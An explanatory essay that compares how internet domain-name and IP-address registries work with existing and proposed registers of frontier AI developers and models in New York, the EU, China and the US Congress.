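# Internet naming and address registries as a model for a registry of frontier AI

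## How internet names and addresses are registered

Computers on the public internet reach one another through numerical Internet Protocol (IP) addresses. People mostly use domain names, such as example.com, which software translates into IP addresses. Both names and addresses need an authoritative list of who holds each one, and the organizations that keep these lists are called registries. Nearly all registries are companies or non-profit associations that work under contracts with one another, supported by little legislation and no treaty.

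Governments, including New York's, have begun to keep registers of AI developers. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Anyone who registers such models, or the companies and chips behind them, will face practical problems that internet registries have handled for decades.

### A name, from purchase to use

Suppose a baker wants the name example.com for a shop's website. (Nobody can actually buy this name, because the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, or IANA, which keeps the top-level lists of internet names and addresses, reserves it for illustrations.) The baker goes to a registrar, a company such as GoDaddy or Namecheap that sells names to the public, and pays to register the name for one to ten years. The baker is then called the registrant.

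The registrar then sends a request to Verisign, the American company that runs the registry for names ending in .com. If nobody holds the name, Verisign records the name, the registrar, the expiry date and the baker's name servers, the machines that will give out the website's address. The baker's contact details stay with the registrar.

Above both companies stands ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a California non-profit that coordinates the top of the system. It sells no names. It accredits registrars, and accreditation brings what ICANN's *Accredited Registrars* page calls "direct access to the gTLD registries". (A gTLD is a generic top-level domain, an ending such as .com or .shop that does not stand for a country.) Each pair of parties has its own contract:

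| Parties | Contract | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Registrant and registrar | Registration agreement | Price, term, the registrant's duty to give correct details |
| Registrar and registry | Registry–registrar agreement | Access to the registry's database, wholesale price |
| Registrar and ICANN | Registrar Accreditation Agreement | Permission to enter names; duties on data, transfers and abuse reports |
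| Registry and ICANN | Registry agreement | The right to run one ending, service standards, fees |

The baker has no contract with ICANN, but ICANN's rules still apply to the baker because the accreditation agreement lists terms that every registrar must put into its contracts with customers. All registrars sign the same text. Tobias Sattler, an adviser to the industry, points out in CircleID's *The gTLD Registrar Market Is Uniform in Rules, Not in Structure* that a registrar with 61 million names has the same obligations as one with none.

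Registries for country endings such as .de set their own terms for registrars, and ICANN's accreditation does not cover these endings. Many of these registries pay ICANN only what they choose to. Together, the country registries gave $2.3 million in the year to June 2026, including $130,000 from DENIC, the registry for .de, according to Domain Brief's *ICANN nimmt mehr ein und gibt für das gTLD-Programm 39 Millionen Dollar*. More than a third of the world's registered names have a country ending. The chain of contracts in the table, which people usually have in mind when they cite ICANN as a model, therefore governs less than two thirds of registered names.

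Now a customer types example.com into a browser. The browser passes the name to a resolver, a server that the customer's internet provider or a company such as Google runs for this purpose. If the resolver has no recent answer in store, it works down from the top:

1. It asks a root server which machines answer for .com.
2. It asks one of those machines, which Verisign runs, for the name servers of example.com.
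3. It asks one of the baker's name servers for the address of the website.
4. It returns the address to the browser, which connects.

The resolver stores each answer for a while, so most lookups skip the first step or two. The registrar is not involved in the lookup unless the baker also rents name servers from it, and ICANN only runs one of the root servers that can answer the first step. If Verisign deletes its entry for example.com, the second step fails, and once the stored answers expire, people who depend on the name cannot reach the website.

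The first step depends on the root zone, the single file that lists which registry answers for each ending. ICANN decides through its policy processes which generic endings go into it, and the two-letter country codes come from an international standard, ISO 3166. IANA's staff process the changes, and Verisign produces and maintains the file under an agreement with ICANN, as APNIC's *Governance of the DNS root zone* (2025) explains. The same company also operates two of the root servers, which publish the file, and runs the registry for the most popular ending.

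The root servers are run much more informally. In the late 1980s Jon Postel, who then ran IANA, arranged for a few interested organisations to operate them, without contracts or payment. There are 13 server names because no more would fit into a 512-byte reply, the largest that all software was sure to accept. Each name now stands for many machines around the world that share one address. The operators still cover their own costs, and as of September 2025 there was no settled procedure for adding or removing operators. APNIC's essay calls this reliance on altruism "concerning", though it grants that the arrangement has coped with the load so far. Resolvers can avoid relying on the root servers by loading the entire root zone in advance and checking a cryptographic digest to confirm that the copy is genuine, and some of the largest already do.

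### A block of addresses, from the pool to the network

IP addresses are distributed through a separate, longer chain that starts with IANA, which holds the global pool. Public Technical Identifiers, an ICANN affiliate, does IANA's daily work under contract. ICANN's *FY26 Budget* (2025) set aside only $12.1 million for all of IANA's functions.

IANA allocates addresses in very large blocks, and only to the five regional internet registries (RIRs): ARIN for the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean; RIPE NCC for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia; APNIC for Asia and the Pacific; LACNIC for Latin America and the rest of the Caribbean; and AFRINIC for Africa. A service level agreement between ICANN and the RIRs sets out IANA's obligations to them.

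An RIR allocates smaller blocks to network operators in its region. For example, an internet provider might receive 203.0.113.0/24, the 256 addresses that begin with 203.0.113 (another block reserved for examples). The provider signs a service agreement with the RIR and pays a yearly fee. It then lends single addresses to its customers, who deal only with the provider. In some countries, if the RIR allows it, a national registry operates between the RIR and the provider.

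The steps so far only create records. For traffic to arrive, the provider also has to announce the block to other networks. It identifies its network as a whole by an autonomous system number, a second identifier from the RIR. Its routers announce to neighbouring networks, with which it has commercial or barter agreements, that it can deliver traffic for 203.0.113.0/24. The neighbours add their own numbers to the announcement and pass it on. Within minutes, routers across the world hold a path to the block.

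Networks can exchange these announcements without consulting an RIR, so a network can announce addresses that belong to somebody else. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, under orders to block YouTube inside the country, announced some of YouTube's addresses to the outside world as well and took the site offline across much of the world for about two hours. Careful operators therefore compare announcements with the RIRs' records and drop the ones that conflict. Anyone who checks a registry before acting, as these operators do, is a relying party.

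The registry for .com runs servers that take part in looking up domain names, so when it deletes a name, the deletion takes effect without anyone else's help. A regional internet registry (RIR) doesn't carry traffic, so if it deletes a block of addresses from its records, traffic keeps flowing until enough other networks act on the change.

### Why there can be only one holder, and why addresses ran out

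If two bakers both held example.com, a resolver could not tell which baker's name servers to use, and one baker's orders might go to the other's inbox. If two unrelated networks announced the same address block, traffic would go to whichever was closer along the network paths, so customers in Lyon and Osaka would reach different companies at the same address.

Both systems prevent this by dividing up the work. The root zone has only one entry for .com. Verisign then has to make sure that there is only one "example" under .com, and can ignore whoever holds example.org. With addresses, IANA never gives the same block to two RIRs, and no RIR gives it to two operators. *RIR Governance Document Version 2* (2025), a set of draft rules from the RIRs' coordinating body, the Number Resource Organization (NRO), would require each RIR to serve a large multinational area that doesn't overlap with any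 other RIR's. The drawback of this method is that it creates monopolies. Thousands of registrars compete for the baker's business, but every .com name has to go through Verisign, and nearly every African network has to go to AFRINIC.

Each identifier has a single holder but need not correspond to a single machine. Hundreds of machines operate behind the 13 root server names, and all the phones and laptops in a household usually share one public address. A registry entry records who is responsible for an identifier, and the holder can put almost anything behind it.

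Names are in no danger of running out. The part before the ending can have up to 63 letters, digits and hyphens, which allows about 10^98 combinations under every ending. ICANN can also add endings. It opened a new application round on 30 April 2026 and planned for 2,000 applications, according to its *Finance and Planning Update* (2026). Short and memorable names are scarce, and some sell for millions. Most names are cheap enough that holders can let them expire. Holders renew about 74% of .com and .net names and an estimated 28.6% of those under the newer generic endings, according to Domain Brief's *Neue gTLDs wachsen binnen eines Jahres um 32 Prozent*.

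An older IP address, under version 4 of the protocol (IPv4), is a number of 32 binary digits, so only 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, are possible. Technical reservations reduce the usable total to roughly 3.7 billion. IANA gave each RIR one of its last five large blocks in February 2011. ARIN's free pool was empty by September 2015 and RIPE NCC's by November 2019. Some RIRs still have small blocks for newcomers, and others keep waiting lists for returned addresses. A network that needs more has to buy addresses from a current holder or make many devices share one address.

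IPv4's successor, IPv6, uses 128 binary digits and has about 3.4 × 10^38 addresses. It has not ended the shortage because the two versions are incompatible. A device with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address, so network operators still want IPv4 addresses. While the pool of IPv4 addresses lasted, the RIRs judged who needed them and handed them out. Because of the shortage, the RIRs now mostly record who holds IPv4 addresses, and a buyer needs the RIR to change that record before other networks can treat the purchase as valid.

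### Who makes the rules

Policy for generic names starts in ICANN's Generic Names Supporting Organization, where registries, registrars, trademark owners, other businesses and non-commercial groups negotiate. If they reach a consensus and ICANN's board adopts it, the policy binds every registry and registrar through the contracts they have already signed. ICANN's compliance department enforces it. The managers of country endings have their own organisation. Governments, individual users, security specialists and the root server operators each have a committee that advises the board. ICANN holds three public meetings a year, in different parts of the world.

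This arrangement is usually called "multistakeholder", a term disliked by the Internet Governance Project (2024), an academic group that has followed ICANN from its early years. Nobody used the term when ICANN and the RIRs were founded, according to the group's keynote at a conference in The Hague. It came into use around 2002 to 2005, during a United Nations summit at which many states challenged ICANN's right to make policy at all. The group argues that any organisation can invite many participants and call itself multistakeholder, and that what matters is who decides. In ICANN's case, private parties decide by contract, and governments are "Advisors to a private corporation". The group openly favours this kind of self-government, so its praise for the results should be discounted somewhat. However, its account of who holds authority fits the contracts, at least since October 2016, when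 the United States government gave up its oversight of ICANN.

Addresses are governed more simply. Each RIR makes policy for its own region through open meetings and mailing lists, where anyone can propose or oppose a rule, even if they hold no addresses. Its members, mostly network operators, elect its board. A few matters, chiefly how IANA distributes the global pool of addresses, need a global policy, which all five RIRs and ICANN must agree to.

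ICANN has little power over the RIRs. Under the NRO draft, it could withdraw recognition from an RIR only after all the other RIRs had recommended it. ICANN, any other RIR, or a group of the RIR's own members (a quarter of them or 2,000, whichever is fewer) could propose the withdrawal. The draft would replace rules from 2001 that covered only the creation of new RIRs. By the time of the draft, AFRINIC's troubles had made the question of removal hard to avoid.

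The companies bound by ICANN's rules also fund it. For each generic name, the registry pays ICANN about 26 cents a year and the registrar pays 20 cents. The registrars vote on their own share, and Fessenden (2026), a vice president at ICANN, confirmed to them that the fee for the coming year had "received the needed approval". In the year to June 2026, registries paid $97.8 million and registrars $67.3 million of ICANN's $174.4 million total income. One registry and one registrar, both unnamed, together supplied 38% of that income, according to Domain Brief, citing the audited accounts.

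### The size of the system

At the end of September 2026 there were 411.6 million registered domain names, 33 million more than a year before, according to CircleID's *DNIB Reports 411.6 Million Domain Name Registrations in Q3 2026*, which gives the main figures from an industry report that Verisign sponsors. Of these, 169.8 million were under .com, 151.4 million under country endings and 56.6 million under the newer generic endings, according to Domain Brief. Most of the rest were under older generic endings such as .net and .org.

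The number of registrars is less certain. ICANN budgeted for 2,618 accredited registrars by June 2026, but Murphy (2026), in *Happy new year expected for domain industry, says ICANN*, reported that it later expected about 400 more, or roughly 3,000 in total. Murphy suspects that much of the increase came from drop-catchers. These firms collect accreditations because each one gives them extra connections to the registry, and so a better chance of registering a desirable name as soon as it lapses.

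The number of accreditations is a poor guide to the number of businesses. Sattler looked at eight of the largest generic endings in 2023 and 2024 and grouped the accreditations that seemed to share an operator, which left 676 registrars. The top 1% of them, about seven firms, took in 52% of the incoming names. He grouped them by matching contact domains and naming conventions, which may have missed some common owners. If so, the market is even more concentrated.

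The RIRs have far fewer members than there are domain name holders, and some RIRs have many more members than others. RIPE NCC has roughly 20,000, and AFRINIC has between 2,000 and 2,500. Most people and companies that use addresses get them from a provider and never attend an RIR's meetings.

### Four jobs

These bodies, from IANA down to a registrar with a few hundred customers, divide four jobs among themselves. They identify each entry with a unique label, decide whom to admit (who may enter names or receive blocks), record who holds what, and remove entries and permissions.

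ICANN and the RIRs should not take on AI as well. The Internet Governance Project considered a wider role for them, with liability for AI applications among its examples, and rejected it because they are not built for such problems and the extra work would probably ruin the work they do now. It also noted that ICANN was lucky, because domain names were a new kind of resource over which national governments, with one exception, had no authority when it began. By contrast, the companies that build frontier models already answer to the laws of the countries where they work.

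The open question is which of the four jobs anyone could do for frontier AI, whether the registry lists developers, models, deployments (models made available for use in a particular setting), agents that act on their own, or the chips that AI systems run on.

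## AI registers that exist or have been proposed

People who call for an AI registry may mean any of four things. A list of developers records which companies build frontier models, and perhaps who owns them. A notification is a report to a regulator that a particular model exists or soon will, which the regulator may keep confidential. A public database of systems lets anyone look up AI products in use, usually by purpose, such as hiring or policing. A licence is permission that a developer must get before releasing a model.

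A licensing authority can refuse an AI model, so it has to judge the model itself. This takes far more staff and knowledge than running a list, notification scheme or database that accepts anyone whose form is complete and truthful. Verisign likewise can't refuse a business a domain name because it dislikes the business's products.

| Kind | Schemes |
|---|---|
| List of developers | New York's disclosure statements; the FRONTIER bill in the US Congress, as introduced in July 2026 |
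| Notification to a regulator | EU notices about the largest models; China's algorithm filings; President Biden's 2023 executive order; the 2023 and 2024 proposals for model registers |
| Public database of systems | EU database of high-risk systems; EU list of models with systemic risk; New York City's list of its agencies' algorithms |
| Licence before release | The MONITOR bill in the US Congress; in practice, China's filings for generative AI services |

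A third bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, comes close to requiring a licence. Other proposals would register AI agents or chips.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), published four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, argued that governments should begin by finding out who was building such models. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, Tino Cuéllar is a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher. Officials knew only what the companies chose to tell them, and the companies could only guess what their rivals had. Corporations, securities brokers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already registered with a government.

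Each country would keep its own register of models, starting near or slightly above GPT-4's level. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run it. Developers would have to confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but they would not hand over the model or the data.

The proposal would also make it illegal for companies, individuals and government bodies to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. A developer that filed an inadequate or deceptive description would face at least de-registration. Hadfield and colleagues present the scheme as much lighter than licensing. It is easier to enter, since any developer who files honestly is registered, but losing registration has largely the same effect as losing a license, because nobody may then lawfully use the model's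 services.

They also expected the register to help separate scrupulous developers from the rest. They reasoned that most developers who comply will mean no harm, so anyone who avoids such a modest duty deserves closer scrutiny. But someone must first notice that a model is unregistered. A customer might do so by asking the developer for proof of registration. If a developer uses its model only in-house, no customer will ask, and the government would need another source of information, such as records of who holds large numbers of chips.

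Hadfield returned to the idea a year later with three co-authors. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out what the form would contain. A developer would report:

- its own details, and whether the public can download the model
- the model's size, general architecture and functions
- the computation, hardware and training data behind it, including where the data came from
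- the security standards that protect it
- the results of any tests the developer had run, and how it monitors the model after release

Developers would register a model before deploying it publicly and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. They could reduce paperwork by grouping related models into a family and keeping full details only for the most capable ones. The threshold would be set just above existing models, so that developers would only have to register the next generation.

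McKernon and colleagues advised against attaching safety standards or a licence to the register, because no tests were yet good enough to show that a frontier model was safe and a regulator would have had little basis for a refusal. They wanted governments to collect whatever tests developers already ran, and to require particular ones once the methods improved. They denied that the register was a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but a wary developer may well doubt this, since they also listed licensing, compulsory off switches and tiered limits on access among the measures it could later support.

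Enforcement would fall mainly on customers. Businesses that use a frontier model would have to verify that its developer had registered it, much as pharmacies must check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. Each model would have a unique identifier. A public web page would show only whether a given model was registered, and developers could display a digital certificate like the ones behind the padlock in a web browser. A company that skipped the check would risk a fine in proportion to its size. McKernon and colleagues saw little point in prosecuting every individual who used a chatbot. They thought the duty would work best between businesses, where phone makers and search engines would demand guarantees from the developers that supplied them.

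Careful network operators similarly check route announcements against the records of the regional internet registries, but they do so voluntarily, whereas this proposal would legally require customers to check.

Developers that failed to register would also pay fines, preferably as a percentage of turnover. A fixed sum is hard to set because an amount that would ruin a university team would hardly bother a large company. McKernon and colleagues cite large fines as precedents. By their figures, Pfizer's $2.3 billion penalty in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses was 4.6% of its annual turnover, and Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023 under European privacy law was around 2%.

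The proposed registers are national because registration has to be enforced. A city or state can set up a register quickly but may lack the legal authority to fine companies and their customers. An international body would have a wider scope, but many governments would have to agree on it first. Countries could use compatible forms and accept each other's registrations, which might eventually lead to a single international register.

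The same proposal would have a government agency run the register, with as little outsourcing as possible. McKernon and colleagues cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft, as warnings against leaving public oversight to private firms. In both who runs the registry and how far it reaches, their proposal is the opposite of the internet's arrangement, in which private bodies serve the whole world or a large part of it. They did model a lower-level part of the proposal, the certificates, on the internet.

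A 2024 survey of existing registers found them thin. New York City had listed its agencies' algorithmic tools since a 2019 mayoral order, giving each tool's name, purpose and date of first use. Amsterdam and Helsinki kept similar lists. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the federal government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but no model had reached that threshold at the time of the survey. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left the United States without a general federal notification requirement.

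### New York's list of developers

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From that day, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" even partly in the state without a current disclosure statement on file (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

The section is part of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended by agreement with the legislature in March 2026. Under the Act, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer is a company that has trained one and has annual revenue above $500 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the statements. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, summarises the whole Act.

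A developer must give every name under which it does business, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts. It must also disclose its owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the statement must name everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or held one in the previous five years. If the developer or its parent is listed on a stock exchange, the statement must name only holders of 50% or more, and most listed companies have none. Federal securities law narrows this gap because it already requires large shareholders of listed companies to identify themselves.

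The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed. The section doesn't require it to publish anything else, but the office has to leave out the contact details, which suggests that it may publish other parts of the statement, such as the owners.

The RAISE Act's list of companies does not include their models. Other parts of the act require a developer to post a report on its own website before it deploys a new frontier model, with the release date, intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments. To find out which frontier models operate in New York, someone would have to visit the website of each company on the list.

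Section 1428 also gives the office no ground for refusing a complete and truthful statement. The wording resembles a licensing requirement, since a developer may not operate without a filing, but the state doesn't examine anything before the developer goes ahead. Customers have no duty to check the list.

The department will divide the expense of administering the entire Act among developers "in pro rata shares", but the section gives no basis for calculating them. ICANN also relies on fees from the companies it oversees, though it can spread them over thousands of registrars and registries, whereas New York will have only a handful of developers to charge.

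A developer that fails to file, or that leaves false information uncorrected, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, which comes to $365,000 over a full year. That is about six and a half hours of revenue for a company with $500 million a year, the smallest the law could reach. The leading developers are much bigger, and for a company with $50 billion a year it is less than four minutes of revenue.

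The office can also collect any unpaid share of the costs, and other penalties may apply. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and failure to file a disclosure statement counts as a violation. If a company at the $500 million threshold ignored the duty for a year and the attorney general won the maximum for a single first violation, the company would owe $1.365 million, a little under 0.3% of its revenue, plus the unpaid costs. A fine of 4% of revenue, the ceiling for serious breaches of European privacy law, would cost the same company $20 million.

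McKernon and colleagues worried about fixed fines because small research teams might have to pay them. New York's law exempts small teams from the filing duty, so the legislature could have set a much higher fine without hurting them.

The low fine probably won't matter for most developers. The form requires little information, and a company with half a billion dollars in revenue has more to lose from a public dispute with its regulator than from listing its offices. The exception is a developer that doesn't want to name one of its owners. Hiding that owner would cost only $1,000 a day, and ownership is the one item on the form that the public could not easily find elsewhere.

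### Notices, a list and a database in the European Union

Under *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, a developer must notify the Commission of each general-purpose model that meets the condition for "systemic risk". A model meets it by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold.

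The notice is due within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers plan their computation before a large training run, so the two weeks can begin before the model exists. McKernon and colleagues proposed requiring registration only before public deployment, when a company might already have used the model internally for months.

A developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the classification stands. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative, for instance when it learns of one that nobody has reported, or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a classification of this kind after six months, but must give new reasons.

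These decisions determine which rules apply. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties, including safety evaluations, but Article 52 doesn't require them to wait for a decision before release. Other parts of the Act give the Commission its powers to restrict or recall a model.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It sets no deadline for publishing the first version and doesn't specify what an entry should contain, so a table of model names alone might satisfy it. Even that would provide model names, which New York's list lacks.

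In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues objected to a draft of the Act that would have required developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, to enter details in a public database. They wanted commercial details to go to governments in confidence. The final Act is a compromise of sorts, under which developers send the evidence to the Commission and the list is public.

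The EU AI Act has a public database, but it covers AI systems classed as "high-risk" because of their purpose, in areas such as critical infrastructure, education, law enforcement and migration. A frontier model isn't listed just because it is powerful. If ten companies build exam-marking tools on the same model, the database could end up with ten entries, and if nobody uses the model for a listed purpose, it would have none. McKernon and colleagues describe the database as mainly a contact directory, with separate rules for safety.

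The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The database will therefore remain a poor guide to high-risk AI in Europe for some time. The European Commission's edition of 27 July 2026 marks no change to Article 52, so the duties to notify and to publish a list remain.

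### China's filings

China has a national register that began with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021. Rules in 2022 and 2023 extended it to AI that generates text, images and other content. McKernon and colleagues reported in 2024 that a provider had to file its name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of making the service public.

The duty to register applies to algorithms that generate content or that have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The register is mainly meant to manage AI's effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption. Computation is not a criterion, so a simple program that picks short videos for millions of viewers must be registered, but a far more capable model need not be if it never leaves the laboratory.

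These filings are formally notifications, but for generative AI services open to the public, the process has worked much more like licensing. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and its local offices review the provider's safety assessment and test how the service answers, above all on politically sensitive subjects. Providers generally wait for the filing to go through before they launch. Both procedures are called *bei'an*, roughly "putting on record", so the name does little to show which one a company faces.

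The Chinese case is relevant to the worry that a register could be a first step toward required approval. Chinese officials could turn part of their register into an approval system without renaming it because they had the power to send filings back and providers had too much at stake to launch without an accepted filing. The 2024 proposal would deliberately create the second condition by barring customers from using unregistered models. Whether it would also create the first would depend on how much discretion officials had to call a filing inadequate.

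### Three bills in Congress

Six members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Under the bill as introduced, large frontier developers would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would maintain a public register of them, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

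*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create the first federal registry of frontier developers, who would have to disclose their owners, at least to the Commerce Department. The author hopes that "we'll finally see who is operating at frontier scale". That is a little optimistic, because the Act defines a large developer as one that, over the previous three years, both had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that had spent several billion dollars of its investors' money and sold nothing would not have to register. It would also fall outside New York's law, which uses only a revenue test.

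The July bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Failing to register for a year could cost $365 million, a thousand times the figure under New York's law.

The bill would license auditors, not models. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation to assess their safety measures. The Under Secretary would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence from the industry. This resembles ICANN's accreditation of registrars more than anything in the New York or EU rules does, because the government would decide which private firms may carry out the assessments.

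The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use for 90 days on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Renewing the order would require a new finding. A provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, would last 45 days.

The July version would also have stopped states from imposing similar duties, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names New York's RAISE Act among the laws this was meant to block. Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three main bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws. It also reports that the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and that Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, is not formally on the new version.

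Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 in a release carried by the Targeted News Service. The act is the clearest example of licensing among the three, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator that approves models one by one will also need a record of them, so a licensing law would produce a register as a by-product.

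Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says more bluntly that the administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The group has a reason to make the present look arbitrary because it campaigns for federal legislation, but the two accounts agree on the main point. If they are right, American developers already need something like a licence, and the criteria for getting one are unpublished.

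The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties: Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and Republican Celeste Maloy. Their 19 November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises safety frameworks, incident reports and more openness from developers, but doesn't mention a register. A fuller discussion draft followed in early December.

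Under that draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This differs formally from the MONITOR Act, under which a developer cannot release a model until someone approves it, but developers might notice little difference in practice because they would have evaluators on site and standards to meet.

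The draft bill also covers models that are never sold, which a customer's check and China's filings would both miss. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to take effect. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

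## Dependence: why anyone needs to be listed

A business that loses its .com name loses its website and its email, so it pays on time and keeps to the registry's terms. A developer whose model is missing from an AI register still has the model. Some people who know the internet's registries well think this difference sinks the comparison. Their argument goes as follows:

1. People obey internet registries because an unlisted name does not resolve, meaning that no browser can find it.
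2. An unlisted AI model runs just as well as a listed one.
3. An AI registry therefore has no force of its own.

Chris McElroy, a search-marketing consultant who has joined several working groups on internet governance, wrote in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, "ICANN manages a root that must be unique. AI has no root." Mark Datysgeld explained the consequence in a comment below the article. Everyone who wants a name to work everywhere needs the same root zone file, so whoever controls it can set conditions. But a developer who dislikes the conditions on an AI model can copy an open model's weights (the trained numbers that make it up), retrain them and run the result elsewhere.

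### Why nearly everyone uses the same root

A resolver can technically use a root other than ICANN's. Each resolver has a short file with the addresses of the root servers, and its operator can replace that file with one that points to other servers with a different list of endings. AlterNIC offered an alternative root in the 1990s, and OpenNIC still does. Newer schemes keep their names on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. *“Alternative” TLD Traffic at the Root* (Lloyd, Gañán and Tajalizadehkhoob, 2023) gives Namecoin's .bit and the Ethereum Name Service's .eth as examples.

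Hardly anyone uses alternative naming systems. In a quick test reported on a mailing list at RIPE (2017), the European network operators' forum, fewer than a dozen of about a thousand measuring devices relied on an alternative root. The volunteers who host these devices are more technically minded than most people, so the share among ordinary users was probably lower still. Among blockchain naming schemes, OXIL (2025) found only four providers, 13% of those it surveyed, whose domain endings work in at least one browser (Brave or Opera) without extra software.

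Whoever moves first is at a disadvantage. If the baker registered shop.bit, customers would get an error unless they or their internet provider had changed a setting that most people never touch. Customers have no reason to change it, because few shops use .bit. A provider could change it for all its customers at once, but it would gain little and would get the complaints if anything broke.

Being first to create an ending doesn't help either. McElroy complains that ICANN sold endings he and others had already created on other roots, and his main example is .biz. Once ICANN had its own .biz, two registries served the same ending, and the older one lost because almost no resolvers consulted it.

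An unlisted name fails because the operators of nearly all resolvers have chosen to use the root that ICANN coordinates. ICANN has no contract with most of them and couldn't punish one that switched to another root. They keep using ICANN's because their customers want names to work.

### Addresses and signed records

Address registries began at a disadvantage because routers did not consult them. *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (IPinfo, 2026) recounts how Pakistan Telecom took YouTube offline in 2008 by falsely announcing a route to YouTube's addresses. The official records showed YouTube as the holder throughout, but PCCW Global, which connected Pakistan Telecom to the wider internet, still passed the announcement on.

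Engineers were already working on a remedy, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of signed records of who may announce which addresses. It works like this:

1. A regional internet registry gives an internet provider a certificate for its block, say 203.0.113.0/24.
2. The provider uses the certificate to sign a record that names the network allowed to announce the block, say network 64500.
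3. Other operators download all such records, check the signatures and pass the results to their routers.
4. When an announcement for the block arrives, the router compares it with the record. An announcement from network 64500 is valid, and one from network 64501 is invalid. If the provider never signed a record, the result is "not found".

The registry can't do anything more. Each network decides for itself whether to reject an invalid announcement, give it lower priority or treat it like any other (Tian, Li et al., *Beyond the Next Hop*, 2026).

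The registries began issuing certificates in 2011, and signing is now common. According to IPinfo, the share of announced blocks that count as valid rose from 54.0% in September 2025 to 70.3% a year later. Much of the rise came from China, where the national registry published records for the big carriers within weeks. China's coverage rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. One file grew from 69 authorisations to 19,975.

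Checking has spread more slowly because each network has to start doing it. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 26.6% of measuring points worldwide are behind a network that filters out invalid announcements. The share was 61.3% in ARIN's region and 13.2% in APNIC's own.

Incentives explain the gap. Signing is easy and protects the signer's own addresses, while checking mostly protects somebody else's and risks blocking a genuine route by mistake, which angers customers. More than 6,000 invalid routes appear on any given day, according to the Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes*, and many come from clerical errors or legitimate practices.

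Still, a few networks can provide most of the protection. For *RScope*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) announced a block of their own addresses, published a record that contradicted the announcement, and watched which networks lost contact with them. Of the 21,827 networks they measured, 1,127 (5%) filtered for themselves. Another 1,815 were protected only because a larger network filtered for them. When Comcast filtered, 94 networks lost contact at the same moment. Sparkle, one of the carriers at the top of the internet's hierarchy, began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating*.

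Filtering has a large effect. IPinfo found that a typical valid route reaches 596 of the routers that feed two public monitoring projects, while a typical invalid one reaches two. Some invalid routes are internal mistakes that would never have travelled far, so filtering may not explain the whole difference. Kentik more cautiously reports that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet.

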